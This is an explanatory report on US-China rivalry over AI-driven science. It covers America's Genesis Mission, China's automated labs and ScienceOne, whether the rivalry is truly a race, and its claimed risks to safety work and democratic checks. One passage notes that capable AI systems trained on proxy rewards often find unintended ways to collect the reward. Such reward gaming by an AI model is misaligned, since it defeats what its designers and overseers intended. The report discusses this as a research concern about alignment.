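# Great-power competition over AI-driven science and its risks for safety and democratic government

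## What the race is said to be and what it is said to threaten

Great-power competition is sustained rivalry between the strongest states over military, economic and technological advantage. Today the main rivals are the United States and China, and they increasingly compete over AI-driven science, which uses artificial intelligence (AI) systems to propose hypotheses, design or run experiments, or analyse results in order to speed up discovery. Politicians in both countries describe this as a race that one side will win. Critics say the race pushes AI developers to cut safety work and weakens democratic institutions in the countries taking part.

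A laboratory in Shenzhen, in southern China, is an example of what China and America are competing over. XtalPi, a drug-discovery firm, runs hundreds of robotic arms there around the clock, with few people present. An AI model generates a hypothesis, sends the robots instructions for testing it, and uses the results to improve the next experiment. In 2025, as part of its search for a drug against a form of stomach cancer, the firm generated millions of possible molecules, narrowed them to hundreds, and had the robots test those on lab-grown tissue. Mint's *With an eye on America, China is beefing up its AI-controlled labs* reports that China's prime minister, Li Qiang, visited early in 2026 and called innovation of this kind "the key to winning the future". By then China had sped up its own programme in response to America's Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump announced late in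 2025.

American officials talk in much the same way. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower". Republican members presented federal spending on AI for science as essential to staying ahead of China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). In November, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government would oppose anything that might "control or stifle" superintelligence, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports. His host, Xi Jinping, called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

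### The two claims

The safety concern is that rivalry makes being first more valuable, so developers hurry and do less safety work, and their AI systems then cause more accidents and are easier to misuse. The developers that matter most here are frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety work covers testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft, delaying its release until the tests are done, and research on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended.

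Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a race to the bottom on safety, in which each competitor cuts precautions because the others might, and all end up less safe than they would choose to be. Researchers use formal models of races to try to work out when this happens. Rendall and his co-authors expect harm because alignment remains unsolved. Developers train models with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways of collecting the reward. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, an essay published in the months after GPT-4's release, had already argued that the faster AI advances, the less time researchers have to learn how to align it. The essay also described a political version of the argument, in which fear of China defeats regulation that would have slowed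 everyone down. It named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who had warned Congress that rules would slow American companies to China's benefit.

By September 2026 the roles had changed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call within a day or so. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. This episode fits a version of the safety claim in which rivalry between states blocks a slowdown that some firms say they want. It fits less well with the simpler version, in which greedy firms race and governments try to hold them back. It is unclear how firmly those firms want to slow down, given what they earn from their most advanced models.

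Haste also doesn't have to mean less safety work. David Sacks, an investor who shaped much of Trump's AI policy, dismissed Amodei's appeal partly because companies already face enormous product liability if their systems enable a damaging cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks meant this as a jibe about motives, but it is also a fair objection to the link between haste and less safety work, since a firm that pays for its own accidents has a reason to be careful however fierce the competition. The objection weakens as the possible damage grows, because liability adds little deterrence beyond the amount that would bankrupt the company.

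The rivalry is also said to threaten democratic government. The argument is that a government that sees a foreign rival as a threat responds with secrecy and emergency powers, which weaken the checks that legislatures, courts and the press place on it. A legislature cannot question officials about a programme it does not know exists, and a judge who sees only the government's account of a classified matter has little basis for challenging it. Emergency powers let the executive act first and seek approval later, and if the rivalry lasts for decades, there is no obvious date for giving those powers up. All this could happen even if every AI system worked as its designers intended.

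Some of the race's language invites this worry. Rendall and his co-authors note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the government create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb under wartime secrecy, and the recommendation leaves open how much of that secrecy a successor would need. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only safeguard the nation needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", which would leave the president to check his own power, although the other branches are supposed to do that. But he wrote this in a social media post, which changes no institution, and in the same few days he told reporters that "we can put guardrails".

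The opposing view is that democracy is in more danger from an authoritarian state winning the race than from the race's effects on the democracies in it. Amodei partly agrees, although he wants a slower pace. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes allows.

### When competition becomes a race

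Both claims assume that being first is worth much more than being second. A contest with this feature is called a technology race, and each side in it gains by hurrying. In most markets, being first matters less. A car maker that releases an electric model a year after its rival still sells cars, and can learn from the rival's mistakes.

The usual reason for putting AI in that class is the prospect of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and his co-authors distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems took over AI research, since each generation would then help to build a better one. Some writers think that the first state to build superintelligence would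 hold a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. It might, for instance, cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by learning to find and destroy the enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that nothing gets through.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and his co-authors cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead before its holder can use it. Superintelligence itself remains a theoretical possibility.

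The incentives in an AI race depend a good deal on how suddenly the gains arrive. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes two limiting cases. In one, capabilities improve gradually as a country spends more on computing. In the other, they jump at some threshold, and a small lead in reaching it could be decisive. If one of two countries is permanently behind, the leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. The follower loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting if the gains are gradual, but waiting may look worse than attacking if they are abrupt. The paper also describes an intermediate, "spiky" case, in which AI is extraordinarily capable in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A country could then be in a race in one field and in ordinary competition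 in another.

Beliefs about who is ahead may matter as much as who is actually ahead. In the late 1950s American policymakers feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and built up forces to close it, although the United States was ahead. Harvard International Review drew the parallel with AI early on, and Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, has recently made a similar point. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up. Qian asked some of them how large a lead would be large enough, and none had a clear answer. These conversations took place on a single trip and prove little about policy. But if the attitude is common, a wider lead would not by itself make anyone feel able to slow down.

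Fear of this kind can reinforce itself through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. AI seems likely to worsen the problem because outsiders find it hard to observe. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capabilities, which even the developers measure imprecisely, and a discovery made inside a small data centre may leave no outward trace. A cautious government that is unsure of its rival's progress will guess high. States have gone to war before to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but they do not rule it out if one side could see that an intelligence explosion was under way in the other.

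### Why faster science matters to states

Defence ministries care who leads in AI mainly because of its use in science. Pruet and his co-authors interviewed senior figures in national security and list faster scientific discovery among the most important capabilities for statecraft, along with planning and awareness of what rivals are doing. OpenAI sells these systems and has an interest in their importance, but the paper is candid about how little anyone knows. Its central example uses simple arithmetic.

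If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the following ten years would produce about a century of progress at the old rate. The United States is planning twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. These submarines deter an attack only as long as an enemy cannot find them. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing technology would be some fifty years ahead of what planners might have expected at the end of that submarine's life. One possible way to find the submarines is with superconducting detectors, which respond to the faint magnetic disturbance of a metal hull. Materials that superconduct at higher temperatures would make these detectors practical at sea. AI has begun to show promise in the search for such materials, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

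A better superconductor would also be very useful in industry, and civilian and military uses overlap in most of this subject. The Haber-Bosch process, invented in Germany, freed explosives makers from dependence on natural saltpetre, and the same chemistry produces fertiliser. Automated laboratories that look for medicines are becoming able to design molecules with particular effects on the body, while some analysts worry that AI could help states or terrorists invent biological weapons. AI research is also a science and could speed up along with the others. Zhou Bowen, who heads the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, believes that models must master the sciences before they can reach general intelligence, and that automated laboratories will help them get there.

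A state that found a way to speed up discovery in general could gain in weapons, medicine, industry and AI at once, rather than in a single technology such as a faster torpedo. Pruet and his co-authors observe that the abilities of frontier models have also tended to rise together, with gains in mathematics, coding and writing arriving at about the same time. The first developer past one important threshold may therefore be the first past many. Private spending on AI is already comparable to military research spending. The American defence department planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. Private AI investment in the United States had passed $100 billion the year before, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on computing infrastructure.

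All this depends on AI making science faster, which is still disputed. Microsoft's chief executive has spoken of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest that AI might even slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would keep those theories in use. Measurements are scarce, and some of the impressive figures are for something narrower than discovery. XtalPi and the solar company JinkoSolar say that they are building a facility to test 1,000 solar-cell prototypes a day, where a human researcher might make one or two. That would be a huge increase in throughput, but it is less clear whether it would lead to new ideas. Mint expects China's automated laboratories to strengthen manufacturing well before they produce a major breakthrough. States have to plan under this uncertainty,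 and waiting for the evidence is also risky because submarines take so long to build.

### What counts as democratic erosion

Testing the claim about democracy requires a way to tell whether checks on government have weakened. Democratic erosion is a gradual weakening of elections, civil liberties, or checks on the executive by courts and legislatures. The opposition may still be able to campaign and win while journalists become more cautious, ministers ignore a court ruling, or a legislative committee stops getting answers to its questions.

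Researchers can look up some of these things, such as who has the right to vote, but others require judgement. The best-known attempt to turn such judgements into numbers is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks experts on each country detailed questions about each year, and aims for at least five experts per question. A statistical model then adjusts for differences in how strict and reliable the experts are, and combines their answers into a score with a margin of uncertainty. V-Dem uses these scores to build indices that run from 0 to 1.

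Its Electoral Democracy Index (E below) covers the fairness of elections, the right to vote, and the freedoms of speech and association without which elections mean little. A separate liberal component (L) averages three things: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. The Liberal Democracy Index combines the two:

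Liberal democracy = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The last term gives extra weight to doing well on both counts, since courts and parliaments protect people best where elections are also fair. If a country's electoral score stays at 0.8 while its liberal component falls from 0.9 to 0.7, its liberal democracy score drops from about 0.72 to 0.60, a decline that anyone who looked only at elections could miss. This is the pattern to look for when testing the claim about democracy, because secrecy and emergency powers would weaken courts and legislatures long before they affected vote counting.

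The indices rely on expert ratings, which may follow the political mood as well as the facts. China already scores near the bottom of the scale, so almost any decline the contest causes will have to appear in the scores of the United States and its democratic allies. A V-Dem score can show that courts or legislatures have weakened, but not why. Democracy can decline for reasons unrelated to China or AI, so attributing a decline to the race also requires evidence of the secrecy or emergency powers through which the race caused it.

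## National programmes and companies competing in AI-driven science

The American government's main programme for AI-driven science is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), presents the mission as part of a race for leadership in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission is run by the Department of Energy, which owns 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and is directed by Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. The department also includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

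Parts of the plan predate the order. Hendrix, in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, likens the plan to FASST, a 2024 Biden-era proposal to link the laboratories' supercomputers and datasets. FASST never got past the planning stage, and an executive order alone could not guarantee that Genesis would. The legal think tank LawAI notes that such an order can assign work to agencies but cannot supply new money or legal authority, so the mission depends on Congress and private companies.

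### How the Genesis Mission works

The Genesis Mission is centred on a computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. The Department of Energy's slide presentation *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* describes the platform's main civilian parts. The American Science Cloud links supercomputers, datasets and instruments at different laboratories, so that researchers, and AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks for them, can use them through a common interface. The Transformational AI Models Consortium prepares scientific data and builds models and reusable software for the project teams.

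One project focuses on rare-earth elements, metals that industry needs but that are hard to separate from one another. AI models that handle molecular structures will propose molecules that bind chosen rare-earth ions and release them when a current is switched on or off. Laboratory experiments and neutron measurements will then test the proposals, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. In a fully automated laboratory like XtalPi's, robots would run those tests.

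Much of the Genesis Mission remains unfinished. Gil told FedScoop (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*) that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to a common standard, but a huge amount of this work was left and many instruments still needed upgrading. In spring 2026 a group of experts was also still working out the platform's cybersecurity and how to vet its users, although the consortium already had teams for "AI self improvement" and for safety and security. LawAI sees the mission as a chance to modernise oversight of research with both peaceful and harmful uses, which suggests that existing oversight was not designed for automated laboratories.

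The goal stated on the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. In MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil applies the goal to all American research and development, public and private, which he puts at $1 trillion a year. Researchers have no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so it would be hard to tell whether the mission had succeeded. The White House has also written of doubling research output, an easier target because a country can raise output simply by spending more.

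The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, broadly supports the mission but thinks it has too many aims. The department began with 26 challenges, ranging from fusion power to predicting water supplies, whereas the Manhattan Project had one goal. IFP would prefer a handful of numerical targets. A few of the 26 challenges already have them. For example, the nuclear power challenge aims to bring reactors into service twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

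### Cancer research and nuclear weapons in one programme

In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) added more than 15 federal agencies to the mission and announced that the Department of Energy had chosen its first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of these, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. By October, the department had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals.

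The full $5 billion is hard to trace. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports the amounts agencies named at the launch. The Department of Energy offered over $250 million for research awards, and NASA's administrator estimated that his agency would contribute over $100 million in the coming years. The defence department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from the 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from the 2027 budget. These amounts total about $1.9 billion. The defence department accounts for roughly four-fifths of that, and most of its share depended on a budget that Congress had not passed.

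The list of national challenges includes both medical and military work. In one challenge, the Department of Energy's supercomputers will train models across hundreds of rare subtypes of childhood cancer, using data from the health department. In another, the defence department and the National Nuclear Security Administration will use AI agents and simulations to shorten the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components, including large metal castings.

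Civilian and weapons work remain partly separate. The nuclear agency funds its security challenges through a separate process, and the platform has secure enclaves for sensitive material. But staff from civilian and weapons laboratories are building the platform's core together, so improvements in simulation or automated testing could serve both kinds of work. A rival government therefore can't easily tell whether an advance was meant for civilian or weapons use, and Congress may hear about the medical results in public but the weapons results only in classified briefings.

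### Budget cuts at home

Trump's fiscal 2027 budget asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, which would have supported the Genesis mission. FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected the request. Both had Republican majorities at the time, so the race with China was evidently not a strong enough argument to get the money. A Senate draft released in November would instead allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices. Gil wants more money and, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), a bipartisan law to keep the mission going under later presidents.

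The same White House budget would have cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under Biden, welcomed the Genesis awards but said they could not replace the foundation, whose grants over decades helped create modern AI (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The foundation says the two programmes complement each other. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has separately argued that too much federal money goes to established institutions and that peer review works against bold ideas. If he is right, better funding choices could make up for some of the lost money, but offsetting a cut of more than half would take a very large improvement.

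Congress did not accept a cut of that size. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators backed reductions of 20 per cent for the foundation and 17 per cent for NASA's science programmes, while the Senate's drafts gave both modest increases. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) finds that, over a longer period, the foundation lost its standing in the executive branch while the appropriations committees kept defending it.

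Gil disputes reports that his office at the Department of Energy is diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). According to IFP, most of the mission's early funding came from the department's regular budget, and most of its challenges grew out of existing laboratory projects. Some of the spending may therefore be for old work under a new name, which would take little money from other research. Any new work would have to be funded at the expense of the department's other work unless Congress provides more money.

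The outcome was still open at the end of November. Temporary funding at roughly 2026 levels was due to expire on 11 December, and Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the talks as deadlocked and a government shutdown as increasingly possible. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), have an obvious incentive to put off the big decisions until then.

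### China's programme and the European ones

China's five-year plan of March 2026 calls for faster exploration of AI-driven research methods, as part of a wider push to "seize the commanding heights in the industrial application of AI". The government's method resembles the American one. Mint describes a "stack" that links the datasets, models and computing power that firms need to run automated laboratories.

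China's main software platform is ScienceOne, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, launched in April 2026 for hundreds of universities and laboratories. It looks like a chatbot, but its models were also trained on data such as seismic waveforms. According to state media, they can do hundreds of tasks, including working out a protein's amino-acid sequence. China's scientific models still tend to lag behind America's, but China may be ahead in getting a system that combines data, agents and computing to users. A researcher at the University of Hong Kong told Mint that he knew of nothing in the United States that combined them in the same way, though the American Genesis platform is meant to do so.

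American start-ups with automated laboratories raised about $1 billion in venture capital in 2025, mostly for ambitious projects such as room-temperature superconductors. Their Chinese counterparts, such as XtalPi, usually prefer research that can quickly earn a profit. One of XtalPi's managers says that the basic cost of running its robotic laboratory is electricity. The company's customers include 17 of the world's 20 largest drug companies, so foreign firms benefit from some of the research that Chinese leaders describe as a way to win.

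European programmes are smaller. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. The British government published its AI for Science Strategy the same month, backed by up to £137 million.

China has caught up with the United States in total research spending. In *China surpasses US in research spending*, published in Down To Earth, Caroline Wagner, who studies science policy at Ohio State University, summarises figures that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released in March 2026. Both countries now spend more than $1 trillion a year. They are level on one measure, and China is ahead after an adjustment for purchasing power, because salaries and equipment cost less there. China also files about three times as many patent applications and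 leads in the most-cited papers. Patent and paper counts partly reflect what a country rewards its researchers for producing, and none of these figures covers AI-driven science separately.

Wagner worries more about American decline than about China's rise. Federal research spending fell from 1.86 per cent of national income in 1964 to about 0.66 per cent in 2021, and businesses, which now do most American research, publish less of it openly than they did forty years ago. She adds that a country needs trained scientists even to use discoveries from abroad. If she is right, cutting basic research to concentrate on a race with China could leave the United States less able to benefit from discoveries made in either country.

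### Companies as partners and competitors

Governments need the companies because the companies own the strongest AI models and most of the computing power. After the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The Department of Energy's first-year Genesis awards total $434 million, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, and the four companies would spend that much in a little over five hours. Most of their data centres serve paying customers rather than science, but the gap is so wide that IFP advises the department to see itself as a coordinator instead of trying to lead in computing alone.

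By November, industry partners had promised the mission a combined $2.5 billion, nearly six times the department's own first-year awards. Much of this is computing time and access to models. Google, for example, pledged $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. Because the companies set these prices, the $2.5 billion may be well above what their contributions cost them.

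OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA are among at least 24 organisations that signed agreements with the department, and members of its consortium gain access to government data, expertise and facilities. A company can't easily reproduce a particle accelerator or eighty years of nuclear research records. IFP also expects that general-purpose models won't be enough for many of the challenges, which will need specially built ones. The government and the companies therefore depend on each other. IFP worries that a badly designed partnership would give industry public money and data without giving government scientists much in exchange. Project teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them.

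Companies also compete in their own right. Start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs are building the kind of automated laboratories that the national laboratories pioneered, and OpenAI and Anthropic announce scientific results under their own names. A government may count these as national successes, but it does not choose the research or decide who may use the model behind it.

### What AI has delivered so far

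Mathematics has produced the largest claims. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include work on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one special class of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. A proof that passes is very reliable, provided the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. According to The Next Web, OpenAI acknowledged that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Those results remain claims until mathematicians check them, which is a large task with 722 manuscripts. Because the model was not public, outsiders also could not repeat the work or find out how many attempts had failed.

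In biology, the argument has been about who deserves credit. Anthropic announced in September that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The objection affects estimates of how much AI speeds up science, though it does not cast doubt on the enzyme system itself. If researchers supplied the crucial findings, the model may have shortened the last stage of a long project, which is useful but much less than making the discovery alone.

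The Genesis Mission has less to show so far, as expected after a year spent mostly building the platform and choosing projects. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) quoted Gil as saying that the teams winning larger grants had "already demonstrated what is possible". The announcement calls the AI tools in these projects "Super Intelligence", but they are nothing like superintelligence in the usual sense.

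The small grants that make up most of the portfolio could provide better evidence. Each pays $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and the team must measure whether AI improves a particular piece of research enough to justify a larger project. Most began with the July awards, so their results should arrive in 2027. If the department publishes the failures along with the successes, a few hundred such measurements would be a far better guide to the pace of AI-driven science than any single discovery.

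## Whether the United States and China are in a race

The United States and China both fund AI-driven science and talk about winning, but they may not be trying to win the same thing. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the two countries. Three contests bear on the claims about safety and democracy: to build superintelligence first, to spread AI through the economy and science, and to gain a military advantage. A government could hurry in one and take its time in the others, and it would behave differently depending on which race it was trying to win.

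| Contest | Stated goals | Spending | Secrecy | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Leaders name it as a national goal | A few enormous training runs get most of the computing power | The state guards models and restricts researchers' travel | Officials waive or shorten tests of the most capable models |
| Economy and science | Targets for adoption and exports | Money goes to factories, power, training and cheap models | Low, since the country wants others to use its products | Officials relax rules for ordinary uses, but unreliable products lose customers |
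| Military advantage | Doctrine calls for speed | Defence budgets and contracts grow | High, with classified programmes | Commanders accept less reliable systems to get them sooner |

Only the contest for superintelligence has anything like a finish line, and nobody agrees where it is. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) points out that no two companies or experts share a definition of "smart". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic contest to a race to secure oil rather than to build nuclear weapons. A country that comes second in the economic contest still gets better factories. The worry that rivals will cut safety work therefore applies mainly to superintelligence and weapons.

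### American statements and American conduct

The most explicit American call to race for human-level AI came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program", according to MeriTalk. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Martina and Tong (2024) reported that Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, and that the commission gave no specific investment plan. The Genesis Mission uses similar rhetoric, but AGI is not its stated goal.

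Trump began his second term with an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes. Six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". It predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits, a claim mostly about economic competition. Vice President JD Vance came closer to describing a contest for superintelligence when he warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the military case most bluntly. He ordered AI into a variety of military systems on the grounds that "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His statement comes close to openly admitting that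 the government is trading safety for speed, as critics fear. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, which collects these statements, disputes the premise behind them.

Democrats have used the same language. Joe Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, though he also called for safeguards. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

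The US government has been inconsistent about selling AI chips to China. The Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and then relaxed its position, as Transformer reported in August 2025. It later allowed Nvidia to ship the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture, and they add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build it.

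Chip sales make more sense as part of the economic contest. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the administration's newer priority is to export the "American AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models around the world. Sacks justified chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as necessary "to win the AI race". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that there is a race to AGI, but mainly among companies based in the United States.

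### What China appears to want

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a hostile account in People's Daily, *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, American intelligence agencies describe China in their 2026 threat assessment as the "most capable strategic competitor" in AI and say it aims to displace the United States by 2030. Leadership in AI could mean exporting more robots and having more factories that run on AI, rather than building superintelligence.

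Most of what Beijing says in public fits the economic reading. Its five-year plan of March 2026 is about industrial applications. Dan Wang, a China specialist at the Hoover Institution, writes in The Freedom Frequency that the state explicitly focuses on manufacturing and has avoided Silicon Valley's talk of mass unemployment and human extinction. In July 2026 China also founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to promote AI governance, which The Irish Times' *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026) treats as part of a bid for dominance. Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China "does not yet appear bent" on racing to superintelligence. They limit this conclusion to what China says and does in public, and a state racing in earnest would have good reason to hide it.

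Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and his co-authors cite a contrary NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai laboratory has government backing, discusses science as a step towards general intelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan of investment, roughly $140 billion, and a Reuters report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice is one of the few signs of Chinese secrecy, although it might reflect fear of arrest or poaching as much as a secret project.

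Wang reports that some Chinese researchers expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner by combining models with robots than by concentrating on better models, as American laboratories do. If they are right, China's industrial strategy of putting AI into factories could also be a programme to build AGI, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

China's shortage of chips makes its intentions even harder to infer. Wang estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months in models and has about seven times China's computing capacity. A country that far behind in computing would probably emphasise applications whether or not it wanted superintelligence. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, but steelworks and electric cars also need power, so the increase doesn't settle whether China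 is pursuing superintelligence.

Beijing's restrictions on imported chips suggest that it is preparing for a long industrial rivalry and is willing to slow its best developers for the sake of self-reliance. According to Wang, Chinese laboratories have to get round these restrictions as well as Washington's, because Beijing wants them to buy domestic chips. He thinks those chips will take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. A government that believed the race would end in three years would let its laboratories buy the best chips they could find. The restrictions don't rule out a faster push by Beijing later, or the possibility that an individual laboratory is already racing.

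The military contest is easier to judge. Both countries regard AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage, according to *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That belief is enough to make each country hurry, whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

### Who gains from the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, has concluded that American actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), his paper with three colleagues, examines technology companies' role. One co-author sets out the case in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. The evidence is mostly public and consists of newspaper advertisements, white papers, essays, congressional testimony, government contracts and press investigations.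 The researchers trace the China argument from 2017 onwards and compare what each speaker said about China with what that speaker wanted from Washington.

Some of those who warned about Chinese competition in AI wanted government contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company received a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

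Others cited competition with China to argue for lighter regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restrictions on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen later cited the danger of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety rules, and lobbyists cited it to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

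A third group wanted export controls. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending. Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, proposed that democracies scale up quickly while denying rivals key chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China and shortly afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

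This record shows that companies made the argument and that many of them profited, but it can't show how much of the profit came from the argument. The Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway, because the technology was improving and Russia and China were arming. The evidence of deliberate persuasion is stronger for 2026, when *Wired* reported that a group linked to a political fund backed by technology investors was offering influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. *People's Daily* retold the story enthusiastically, though it has its own interest in the matter as the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party.

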